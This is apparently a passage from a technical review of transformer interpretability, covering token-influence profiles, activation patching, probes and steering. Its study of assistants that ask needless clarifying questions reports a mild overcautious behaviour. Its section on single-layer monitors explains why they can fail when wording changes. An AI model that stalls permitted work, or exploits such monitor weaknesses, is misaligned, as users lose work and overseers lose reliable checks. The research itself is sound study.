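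Another reason to be cautious about the trained model's gradients is that Chowdhury measured how each token affects the sum of all the logits. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so this sum captures exactly the part of the output that doesn't affect the prediction. This is probably harmless in a random network, where any direction of the output should give a similar profile, but it may not be in a trained one.

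### How strong is the last token's anchor?

Residual connections give the last token an "anchor" with weight $(1-\alpha)^L$, which shrinks exponentially with depth unless $\alpha$ is small. Herasimchyk and colleagues make the same point about the limit of infinite depth. The formula contradicts Chowdhury's claim that the anchor is of order one, meaning that its size does not shrink as the network gets deeper.

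The identity path's contribution stays constant with depth only before the shares are normalised. Chowdhury's model starts as $(I + \gamma M)^L$, where $M$ is the uniform attention matrix, $\gamma$ is the strength of attention and $L$ is the number of layers. In this form, the identity path contributes exactly 1 at any depth. But each row sums to $(1+\gamma)^L$. Dividing by that total gives the identity path a share of $(1-\alpha)^L$, with $\alpha = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$, so its share is diluted as layers are added.

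For 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury's formula gives the following values, where an even share is 1/2,048 of the total:

| $\alpha$ | Last token's share of all influence | Middle token, relative to an even share | Last token relative to middle token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 55% | about 1,100 times |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 46% | about 350 times |
| 0.2 | 0.47% | 13% | about 70 times |
| 0.5 | 0.000006% | 0.012% | about equal |

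The last token is a strong anchor only when $\alpha$ is small, but the middle of the text then keeps about half the influence it would have if all tokens counted equally, which is too much to fit the "dead zone" that Chowdhury describes. A large $\alpha$ leaves the middle with little influence, but it also removes the anchor. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the last token has no more influence than one halfway through the text.

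The last token would still stand out on a graph because it has about 85 times the influence of the token just before it. A visible spike at the last position therefore doesn't show that this token has a substantial share of the total influence.

Chowdhury's claim that tokens in the middle of the input have influence of order $1/(L-1)!$ holds only without residual connections. With them, the sum over paths includes paths that go through attention just once, which do not have this factor. Chowdhury acknowledges that paths mixing attention and residual connections raise the minimum influence.

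### Influence layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about depth. They object that rollout doesn't measure what each position contributes to the actual prediction, so they use *layer conductance* instead. This method gradually changes the input from zeros to the real text and measures how much of the effect on the output passes through each position at a given layer.

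One study slid a window of ten words along eight texts, so that the same words appeared at every position, and examined four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. The last two positions carried 30 to 40 per cent of the importance in early layers, and the last position carried nearly all of it in the final layer. The first positions had slight extra importance, which mostly faded with depth. Shuffling the words hardly changed how importance was distributed across positions, so the distribution doesn't depend on grammar or meaning.

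In rollout analysis, stacking layers favours the beginning of a text, while in conductance analysis importance moves towards the end. Both results can be right because rollout traces influence back to the original tokens, while conductance at a late layer measures the importance of the position that holds the information by then. The prediction is computed only from the residual stream at the last position, so importance has to end up there whatever its source. If layer 10 copies information from the first token to the last position, conductance after layer 10 attributes the importance of that information to the last position. The conductance result therefore shows roughly when attention finishes gathering information, not where that information came from.

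### Tracing one prediction back to its tokens

An average profile can't explain why a model preferred one answer on one text. For this, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combine rollout with direct logit attribution. Their method, *ALTI-Logit*, works in three steps:

1. For each layer, calculate how much attention adds to the logit difference from each position it reads.
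2. Estimate what fraction of the stream at each of those positions came from each original token, using a version of rollout that takes the copied vectors into account.
3. Multiply the two and add up the results over positions and layers.

In their illustration, attention reads two positions, which add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, so it is credited with $10\cdot\tfrac12 + 4\cdot\tfrac14 = 6$. They also tested a real prediction, asking why GPT-2 Small continued "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". The logit for "has" was 3.1 higher, and the method attributed the choice mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb's form.

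On several sets of such grammatical choices, ALTI-Logit identified the relevant word more reliably than gradients or word deletion. A simpler version without the rollout step did about as well overall, but worse when the relevant word was far from the verb. This is evidence that the mixing of tokens in earlier layers matters for long-distance attribution. These results don't prove that the attributions are faithful, because a model can choose the right verb by relying on a word other than the grammatically relevant one.

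ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the MLPs' contributions among the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to Llama models, explains that it also holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant. Like attribution graphs, ALTI-Logit therefore doesn't count a token's influence in directing attention to another token.

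*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh, 2023) splits the final stream into one vector per input token, and these vectors add up exactly to the original. Removing a token's vector and recalculating the probabilities measures that token's importance from a single run. By this measure, models rely most on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or on different expressions for the same person or thing. As with direct logit attribution, an exact split of one run doesn't predict what would happen if the token were absent from the text.

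### From influence to retrieval

Much of the interest in U-shaped profiles comes from a practical problem called *lost in the middle*, in which language models often find information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long text than when it is near either end. An influence profile with the same shape is a plausible cause, but none of these studies shows that it causes the problem.

Rollout omits a good deal, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's internal states develop. The theories of Wu, Herasimchyk and Chowdhury all leave out MLPs, which can strengthen the residual stream more at some positions than at others and change where later layers attend. The theories still closely match measured profiles, which suggests that these effects largely average out over many texts, though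 they may matter for a single prediction.

The measured profiles are also only a proxy for influence. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, and zeroing an embedding gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. The two measures agree fairly well, so the U-shape is probably not an artifact of either one.

To answer a question about a fact in the middle of a text, a model has to attend to that fact because of its content. A low average influence for the middle can conceal a strong response on the few occasions when the answer is there. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval for future work, and Chowdhury says explicitly that the gradient doesn't measure retrieval accuracy.

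Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggest that training data matter too. Accuracy was lower in the middle of the list only when the networks had positional encodings and the answers in their training examples tended to be at either end. Natural text may have a similar bias, since writers often put important information first or last, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Scaling attention up or down could test more directly whether the profile causes the retrieval problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues have shown that this scaling shifts influence between the two ends of a text in the predicted direction. If the profile does cause the problem, the scaling should also change how accurately a model retrieves facts from different positions, by amounts that follow the shift in influence.

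## At which layer a decision is formed

Influence profiles describe which tokens affect a prediction, but not how deep in the model the answer forms. Many studies name a single layer at which a model makes a decision. Since every layer adds to the same sum, such a claim can have several meanings, and each may pick out a different layer, far from the others.

### Four meanings of "formed"

Suppose a model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome" and a matching Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris". Someone who says that the decision forms at layer $k$ could mean that from this layer on, the answer is:

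- *readable*: a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on internal states from many prompts, can predict the answer from the residual stream.
- *visible*: the logit lens ranks "Rome" above "Paris".
- *switchable*: copying in the state from the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Paris".
- *settled*: nothing that later layers add puts "Paris" ahead.

To call an answer settled is to make a claim about all the layers after $k$, so examining layer $k$ alone cannot establish it.

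In the five-number example, the running total is positive at every layer, so the logit lens ranks the first answer higher from the embedding onward. Layer 3 writes the most, but layer 1 has a larger total effect.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a precise definition of a settled answer, although they apply it to the tokens a model writes instead of its layers. After each token $t$ they calculate

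$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The model counts as committed from the first token where $\delta_t$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88 per cent) and after which its preferred answer never changes. Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines before giving its verdict on questions such as whether a sum of four numbers is even. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. It sometimes committed to a wrong answer, so the measure tracks the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

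The definition carries over to layers if $D_l$ is the logit difference that the logit lens gives for the stream entering layer $l$, and $D_L$ is the final one:

$$k_{\text{settled}} = \min\{\,k : |D_k| \ge \gamma \ \text{ and } \ \operatorname{sign} D_l = \operatorname{sign} D_L \ \text{ for all } l \ge k\,\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the required lead. Researchers can calculate the layer at which the decision is formed only after the run has finished, because any later layer might still reverse the lead.

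### The argument from swapping states

Claims that a decision happens at a particular layer often rest on activation patching at the last position. The argument runs as follows:

1. Prompts A and B lead to different answers.
2. Copying B's last-position state into run A at a layer below $k$ leaves A's answer in place.
3. Copying it at layer $k$ or above produces B's answer.
4. The last position's state at layer $k$ therefore contains what determines the answer.
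5. So the model makes its decision at layer $k$, and later layers only pass it on.

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the right answer. When the researchers swapped the output of whole layers at the last position, the answer flipped at around layer 15 of 32. They conclude from this that later layers merely transmit the decision.

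The first three steps are observations and the fourth follows from them, but the fifth does not. The difference that a patch at layer $k$ introduces is

$$h^B_k - h^A_k = \Delta h_0 + \sum_{l<k} (\Delta a_l + \Delta m_l)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs at the last position. The patch thus contains everything written there before layer $k$. If both prompts end in the same token at the same position, $\Delta h_0$ is zero, and the first difference must come in through attention.

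Patching the final state $h_L$ always works because it reproduces run B's logits exactly. The informative result is the lowest layer at which the patch succeeds. From that layer on, attention no longer brings in enough information from run A's earlier tokens to restore A's answer. The model may have computed the answer long before that layer, or may compute it long after.

Suppose that layer 10 computes "Rome" at the position of "Colosseum", and attention in layer 20 copies it to the last position. Patching the last position then succeeds only after layer 20, ten layers after the model computed the answer. If instead attention in layer 8 copies only the landmark's identity, and the MLP in layer 25 looks up its city, the patch succeeds at layer 9, well before any layer has computed the city. Lincroft and colleagues' experiment may be an example of the second case, since the state they copied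 decoded to "France" but made the model answer "Paris".

Patching a single layer's contribution, $a_l + m_l$, replaces only one term of the sum, so it can give a different result from patching the whole state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A leads by 1.0 in run A and trails by 1.0 in run B, that five layers each account for 0.4 of this change, and that a patch doesn't change what later layers contribute. Copying the whole state after the third of these layers from run B into run A shifts the logit difference by 1.2 and flips the answer, even though the third layer contributes no more than each of the other four. Copying any one layer's contribution leaves answer A ahead by 0.6.

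A graded measure makes such a build-up easier to see. Bhattacharyya and Wein use

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_A}{D_B - D_A}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces run B's logit difference. In the invented example it would rise evenly from 0.2 to 1, with no sign of a special layer.

Other results in the same study make it doubtful that later layers are passive. Direct logit attribution showed that attention in layer 22 mostly pushed the output towards "able". This push could settle a close case seven layers after the supposed decision. Bhattacharyya and Wein also write that swapping activations in the higher layers cannot reverse the output. This may be true of one layer's contribution, or of the state at "so" or "yet", but it cannot be true of the whole residual stream at the last position.

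### When information reaches the last position

Comparing patches at the last position with patches at earlier tokens shows when information moves between them. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all 144 prompts of the form "Four months from March is". To change the starting month, they added the difference between the average states for two months to the stream at "March". This shifted the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, as did a similar change to the number of months. They also edited the last position, using average states from prompts with different predicted answers, and this worked mainly in the last third. Two similar tasks, with days of the week and hours on a clock, gave the same pattern.

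Haim and McNamee interpret the change as a sharp transition from processing context to forming a prediction. It could equally mark the end of a transfer from "March" to the last position. An edit at "March" stops working once the last position has finished reading from that token. An edit at the last position can do little before then, partly because the average states there probably differ little between answers, which makes the added vector short. The results don't show whether the model adds the interval to the month before, during or after the transfer.

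Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, traced such a transfer more closely in models that answer questions about images. Some of these models correctly say that one object is to the left of another when the options are "left" and "right", but choose "behind" when it is added as a third option. They selected 55 clear cases in seven models, each a combination of model, images and options. With two options, the model was always right, whatever their order. Adding the third lowered accuracy, counting only answers that were right in every order, by 98 percentage points on average, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 17.

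Ma and colleagues then swapped the last position's state between matched two-option and three-option runs. Copying the two-option state into the three-option run restored every answer from about 60 per cent of the model's depth, averaged across models. Copying in the other direction began to cause errors at about 64 per cent. The first figure marks complete success and the second marks the first error, so the gap would be wider if both directions used the same threshold.

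In one model, the 24-layer InternVL2-1B, they also patched the position of the added word. Patches there restored the model's preference for the right answer up to layer 12, and patches at the last position did so from layer 14. To check whether these were two stages of one route, they patched the added word at layer 12 and then reset the last position to its original state at layer 14. This removed 64 per cent of the improvement, so most of the effect passed through the last position's state at layer 14 and the rest took other routes.

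The comparison shows that the relevant information arrives around layer 14, or 61 per cent of this model's depth. A patch at the last position alone would have suggested that the model makes its choice at that layer.

The influence carried forward could be a finished preference or just the meaning of the added word. Copying 500 of the 4,864 neurons in layer 12's MLP at the added word restored 42 per cent of the lost margin, while copying 500 random neurons restored 6 per cent. But most of the influential neurons responded differently to different direction words, so they may only represent which word is there, with the options compared in later layers. The detailed analysis covers only one case, with 30 prompts.

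### What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examines which layers produce results that later computation depends on and which only adjust the next prediction. The main experiments run Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten maths problems from GSM8K.

The size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream, $\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert / \lVert h_l\rVert$, stayed roughly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle. The drop was largest for attention. Contributions grew again in the last few layers. Their direction also changed around the middle, from pointing partly against the existing stream in most first-half layers to pointing partly along it in the second half. The researchers interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them.

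A short vector can still decide an answer, so the researchers also skipped layers and let the rest of the model run. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers wrote, which is consistent with late layers being nearly independent of each other.

A variant of the test separated effects on current and future predictions. It skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. Layers in the second half, apart from a few at the very top, then had almost no effect on later layers. The second half also affected predictions much less than the early layers did. What most late layers write at one token therefore has little effect on later tokens. But when the measurement included the current token, skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

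At the same depth, around the middle of the model, the logit lens predictions began to move steadily closer to the final ones, and the two lists of top five tokens began to overlap much more. The researchers conclude that the first half of the layers gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the probabilities for the current token.

Another test replaced the state of a single token at one layer with an average state from other texts. In a simple arithmetic prompt, tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and very little after that. By this measure, the transfer of information to the last position ends about halfway through the model, where the other measures also changed.

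These measurements take the largest effect over all positions and prompts. The absence of an effect on future tokens is therefore convincing, since even the most sensitive position responded little. The comparison between early and late layers for the current token is less certain, because a few sensitive positions could produce the high values. Most results are also shown as plots, and with only ten problems the exact boundary is uncertain.

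"Refining" can include changing the answer. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 0.3 logits halfway through the model and the later layers add 0.5 in favour of "Rome", they have reversed the decision. Measuring agreement with the final top five tokens can miss such a reversal, because both candidates may be in the top five throughout.

The pattern also varies between models. It was weaker in the smaller Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers worked largely independently of each other, and it began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64.

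### Board games and agents that ask too much

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and looked for the layer at which it becomes possible to switch the model's choice of move. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece but have different best moves. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, they copied the hidden state at the answer position from one board's run into the other's.

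With the other board's state patched in at layer 25, the model played that board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. A state from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 pairs. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the decision lies in the late layers.

Without a patch, the model found the best move for its own board in 72 of the 100 pairs. If it plays the paired boards equally well, even copying the final state would produce the other board's best move only about 72 times. A patch at layer 25 should come close to that limit because so few layers remain, so its success is less surprising than it looks. The failure at layer 21 is more informative, because it means the answer position either still lacked the deciding information or could still get it from the original board. The experiment can't show where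 the model worked out its move without matching patches at the tokens that describe the board.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, compared one decision across five model families. Their models acted as assistants in a small workspace with three items and received instructions such as "Ship the Sam draft now". Even when only one item matched, most of the models usually asked which one the user meant. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would ask or act, and used its direction $d$, scaled to length one, to edit the stream at the last position:

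$$h' = h + (c - d\cdot h)\,d$$

This sets the stream's component along $d$ to a chosen value $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. In the mild version, $c$ was the average for cases where the model acted. In the strong version, $c$ was set beyond that average by the full distance between asking and acting cases. They selected the best layer on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

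| Model | Layers | Selected layer | Relative depth | Questions turned into actions, strong edit | Mild edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 28 | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| gemma-2-2b | 26 | 21 | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 21 | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 22 | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

The high success rates require the strong edit, which pushes the state well beyond its usual value when the model acts. The mild edit changed no more than a fifth of the decisions in four of the five families. Random directions changed no decisions at the selected layers, but the researchers tested them only with the mild edit, which barely moves the state in those directions. The strong edit therefore has no control of equal strength.

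It is also unclear what the edited direction represents. In gemma-2-2b, Zavattari and colleagues found a second direction by comparing runs where they told the model always to ask with runs where they told it never to ask. At the mild strength, this direction changed all 76 test cases, while the probe's direction changed only 9. The edits in that model may therefore act on a general tendency to reply with questions rather than on a judgement about the particular request.

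### Readable but not in control

Probes can often read an answer at much earlier layers than those where an intervention can change it. In Ma and colleagues' cases, a probe at the first layer could read the true direction from the last position with over 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Patching that position became fully effective only at about 60 per cent of the model's depth. The probe also succeeded on prompts where the model chose the wrong direction, so correct information can be present throughout the model without determining its answer.

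A probe can pick up anything in the prompt that correlates with the answer. Zavattari and colleagues' probes predicted almost perfectly, in the middle and late layers, whether the model would ask or act. But for Qwen, a simple classifier given only the prompt's words and basic features reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. Near-perfect prediction from an internal state is therefore weak evidence that the model has decided anything by that point.

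A model can even represent a fact that seems essential to a choice without the choice depending on that representation. Zavattari and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five families, the internal state clearly indicated an unambiguous request even when the model went on to ask a question. They edited this signal in two families to make the request look even clearer, which removed at most 1 of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma-2-2b. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the internal reading was more uncertain when the model asked unnecessary questions.

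Nagar and Tan found a similar result for whose turn it is. A probe identified the player to move with perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The two players' moves were numbered in different ranges, so changing the turn should have moved the answer from one range to the other. Adding the difference between the two players' average states never moved it, at any of six layers or at any strength tested.

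Zhang and colleagues studied a model's preference between two answers, $\delta_t$. A linear readout recovered $\delta_t$ best at around layers 20 to 22 of 36, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 at layer 21. But steering the residual stream shifted $\delta_t$ only slightly, seldom changed which answer the model preferred, and did not reliably change the answer it eventually wrote.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* that readable information and control over a decision can be distributed differently within a model. They tested models that judge from recorded speech whether a person is cognitively healthy or impaired. In three of the five models suitable for the analysis, removing certain sets containing 0.5 per cent of the MLP neurons strongly shifted the verdict. In Kimi-Audio, one such removal changed 88 per cent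 of correct "healthy" verdicts to "impaired", compared with 16 per cent for random sets of the same size.

Classifiers trained on the activity of those neurons predicted the diagnosis with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, better than the models' own answers (0.67 to 0.84), but classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well. Removing the influential neurons mainly biased the model towards one verdict. These neurons acted mostly before the final position, often at the question and answer options, so a search limited to the final position would have missed much of their influence.

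Failed steering shows only that the tested direction did not control the answer at the tested layers and positions. The model may still use the information. The edit may use the wrong direction, come after other positions have received the signal, or leave a second copy in place. Self-repair can also hide the edit's effect.

### Why the depths differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Zavattari and colleagues report the layer where their edit worked best, but in OLMo-3-7B it worked almost equally well from layer 17 to layer 21. Reporting the first effective layer instead would move the result from 66 to 53 per cent of the model's depth. In Phi-4, the edit worked every time from layer 22 to layer 34, almost a third of the model. The layers tested also limit precision. Nagar and Tan's patching results leave a gap between layers 21 and 25, and Zavattari and colleagues tested no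 layer above 28 in Qwen.

The selected layers vary more as a share of depth than by layer number. They fall between 55 and 81 per cent of the way through the five models in the table, but in four of the models the selected layer is 21 or 22. This may be a coincidence, because the researchers tested few models and layers. But when *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. That result comes from only one pair of models.

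Models differ even on the same task. Ma and colleagues tried to repair the wrong answers by zeroing parts of the state at the added word. The depth at which this stopped working ranged from 26 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B to 67 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B. The last position apparently finishes reading from the added word much earlier in some models than in others.

Tasks differ in what the last position has to collect and how much processing remains afterwards, but harder questions are not necessarily decided in deeper layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Llama and Qwen models relied on much the same layers regardless of how difficult a maths problem was or how many steps a question required. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, so training probably matters too.

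The layer at which a decision forms depends on what counts as forming, as two studies of almost the same model show. In Gemma-2-2B, Lys and colleagues found that the logit lens output shifts from the current token to the next at around layer 17. In the instruction-tuned version, Zavattari and colleagues' edit worked best at layer 21. These results can both be correct, because the first concerns when a prediction becomes visible and the second concerns when a particular choice is easiest to change.

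### Monitoring a model from one layer

A developer might want to monitor a single layer for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. The monitor only has to predict the decision reliably, so it can use a signal that doesn't control the decision.

Zavattari and colleagues built a monitor for Qwen2.5-3B that intervened only when one probe indicated a clear request and another indicated that the model was about to ask. It then edited the residual stream once to make the model act. In three tests of 200 episodes each, failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16. The ambiguity signal was useful for deciding when to intervene, even though editing it had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

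A monitor of this kind depends on a correlation that may not hold in new circumstances. Zhang and colleagues' readout correlated at about 0.95 with the model's preference on prompts like those it was trained on. When they trained it on other versions of the task and applied it to prompts with new wording, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A readout trained on all the versions together worked well, so the information was still there, but it lay along a different direction. A monitor could therefore fail without warning when users phrase their requests differently.

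The best layer for an intervention also depends on the model. A developer who took the best layer for Mistral-Nemo-12B and used the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-3B would choose layer 20, where Zavattari and colleagues' edit changed no decisions, even though a probe might still predict the decision at that layer.

Monitoring an early layer leaves more time to intervene, but later layers can still change the answer. Monitoring a late layer predicts the current token more reliably, but by then the information that matters may already have passed from earlier tokens to later ones. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B also reveal little about what the model will use at future tokens. Combining several layers and positions would probably work better for monitoring a plan that unfolds over many tokens.

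Knowing the layer where an edit works is not enough to determine which weights to change. Zavattari and colleagues fine-tuned each model to stop asking unnecessary questions, once by adjusting all layers and once by adjusting only those around the selected layer. Adjusting only those layers worked consistently only in Qwen. It caused the behaviour to collapse in gemma-2-2b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, removed too many legitimate questions in OLMo-3-7B, and gave results that varied between runs in Phi-4.

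### What would justify naming a layer

No single test covers all four meanings, but a combination could support a specific claim:

1. *Find when the information moves.* Patch both the last position and the tokens that supply the information, at every layer and in both directions between the two prompts.
2. *Find which layers change it.* Patch the attention and MLP contributions one at a time, at each of these positions. Path patching can then separate direct from indirect effects.
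3. *Test whether later layers could overturn it.* Combine run A's state at layer $k$ with everything that later layers add in run B.
4. *Check the result on new prompts.* Choose the layer on one set and test it on another with different wording, using unrelated donor states and equally large random edits as controls.

The additive structure of the stream makes the third test easy. The combined state at the last position is

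$$h^A_k + (h^B_L - h^B_k)$$

which requires no further run beyond applying the final normalisation and output matrix. If A's answer still wins, then by layer $k$ its lead is large enough to withstand what the later layers write for B. If B's answer wins, the later layers still have the power to decide, even if a whole-state patch at layer $k$ would have switched the answer.

Naming one layer would be reasonable if its contribution alone switched the answer in both directions, those of its neighbours did not, and the answer then survived the third test. Among the 2026 studies, Ma and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. They patched two positions, tested individual components and checked a held-out case. Even so, their evidence supports only a range of layers, with information about the added word reaching the last position at around layers 12 to 14 in one small model. If many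 layers each supply a small part of the final lead, as in the example with five equal contributions, the decision is not formed at any single layer, and a graph of how the lead builds up describes it better.
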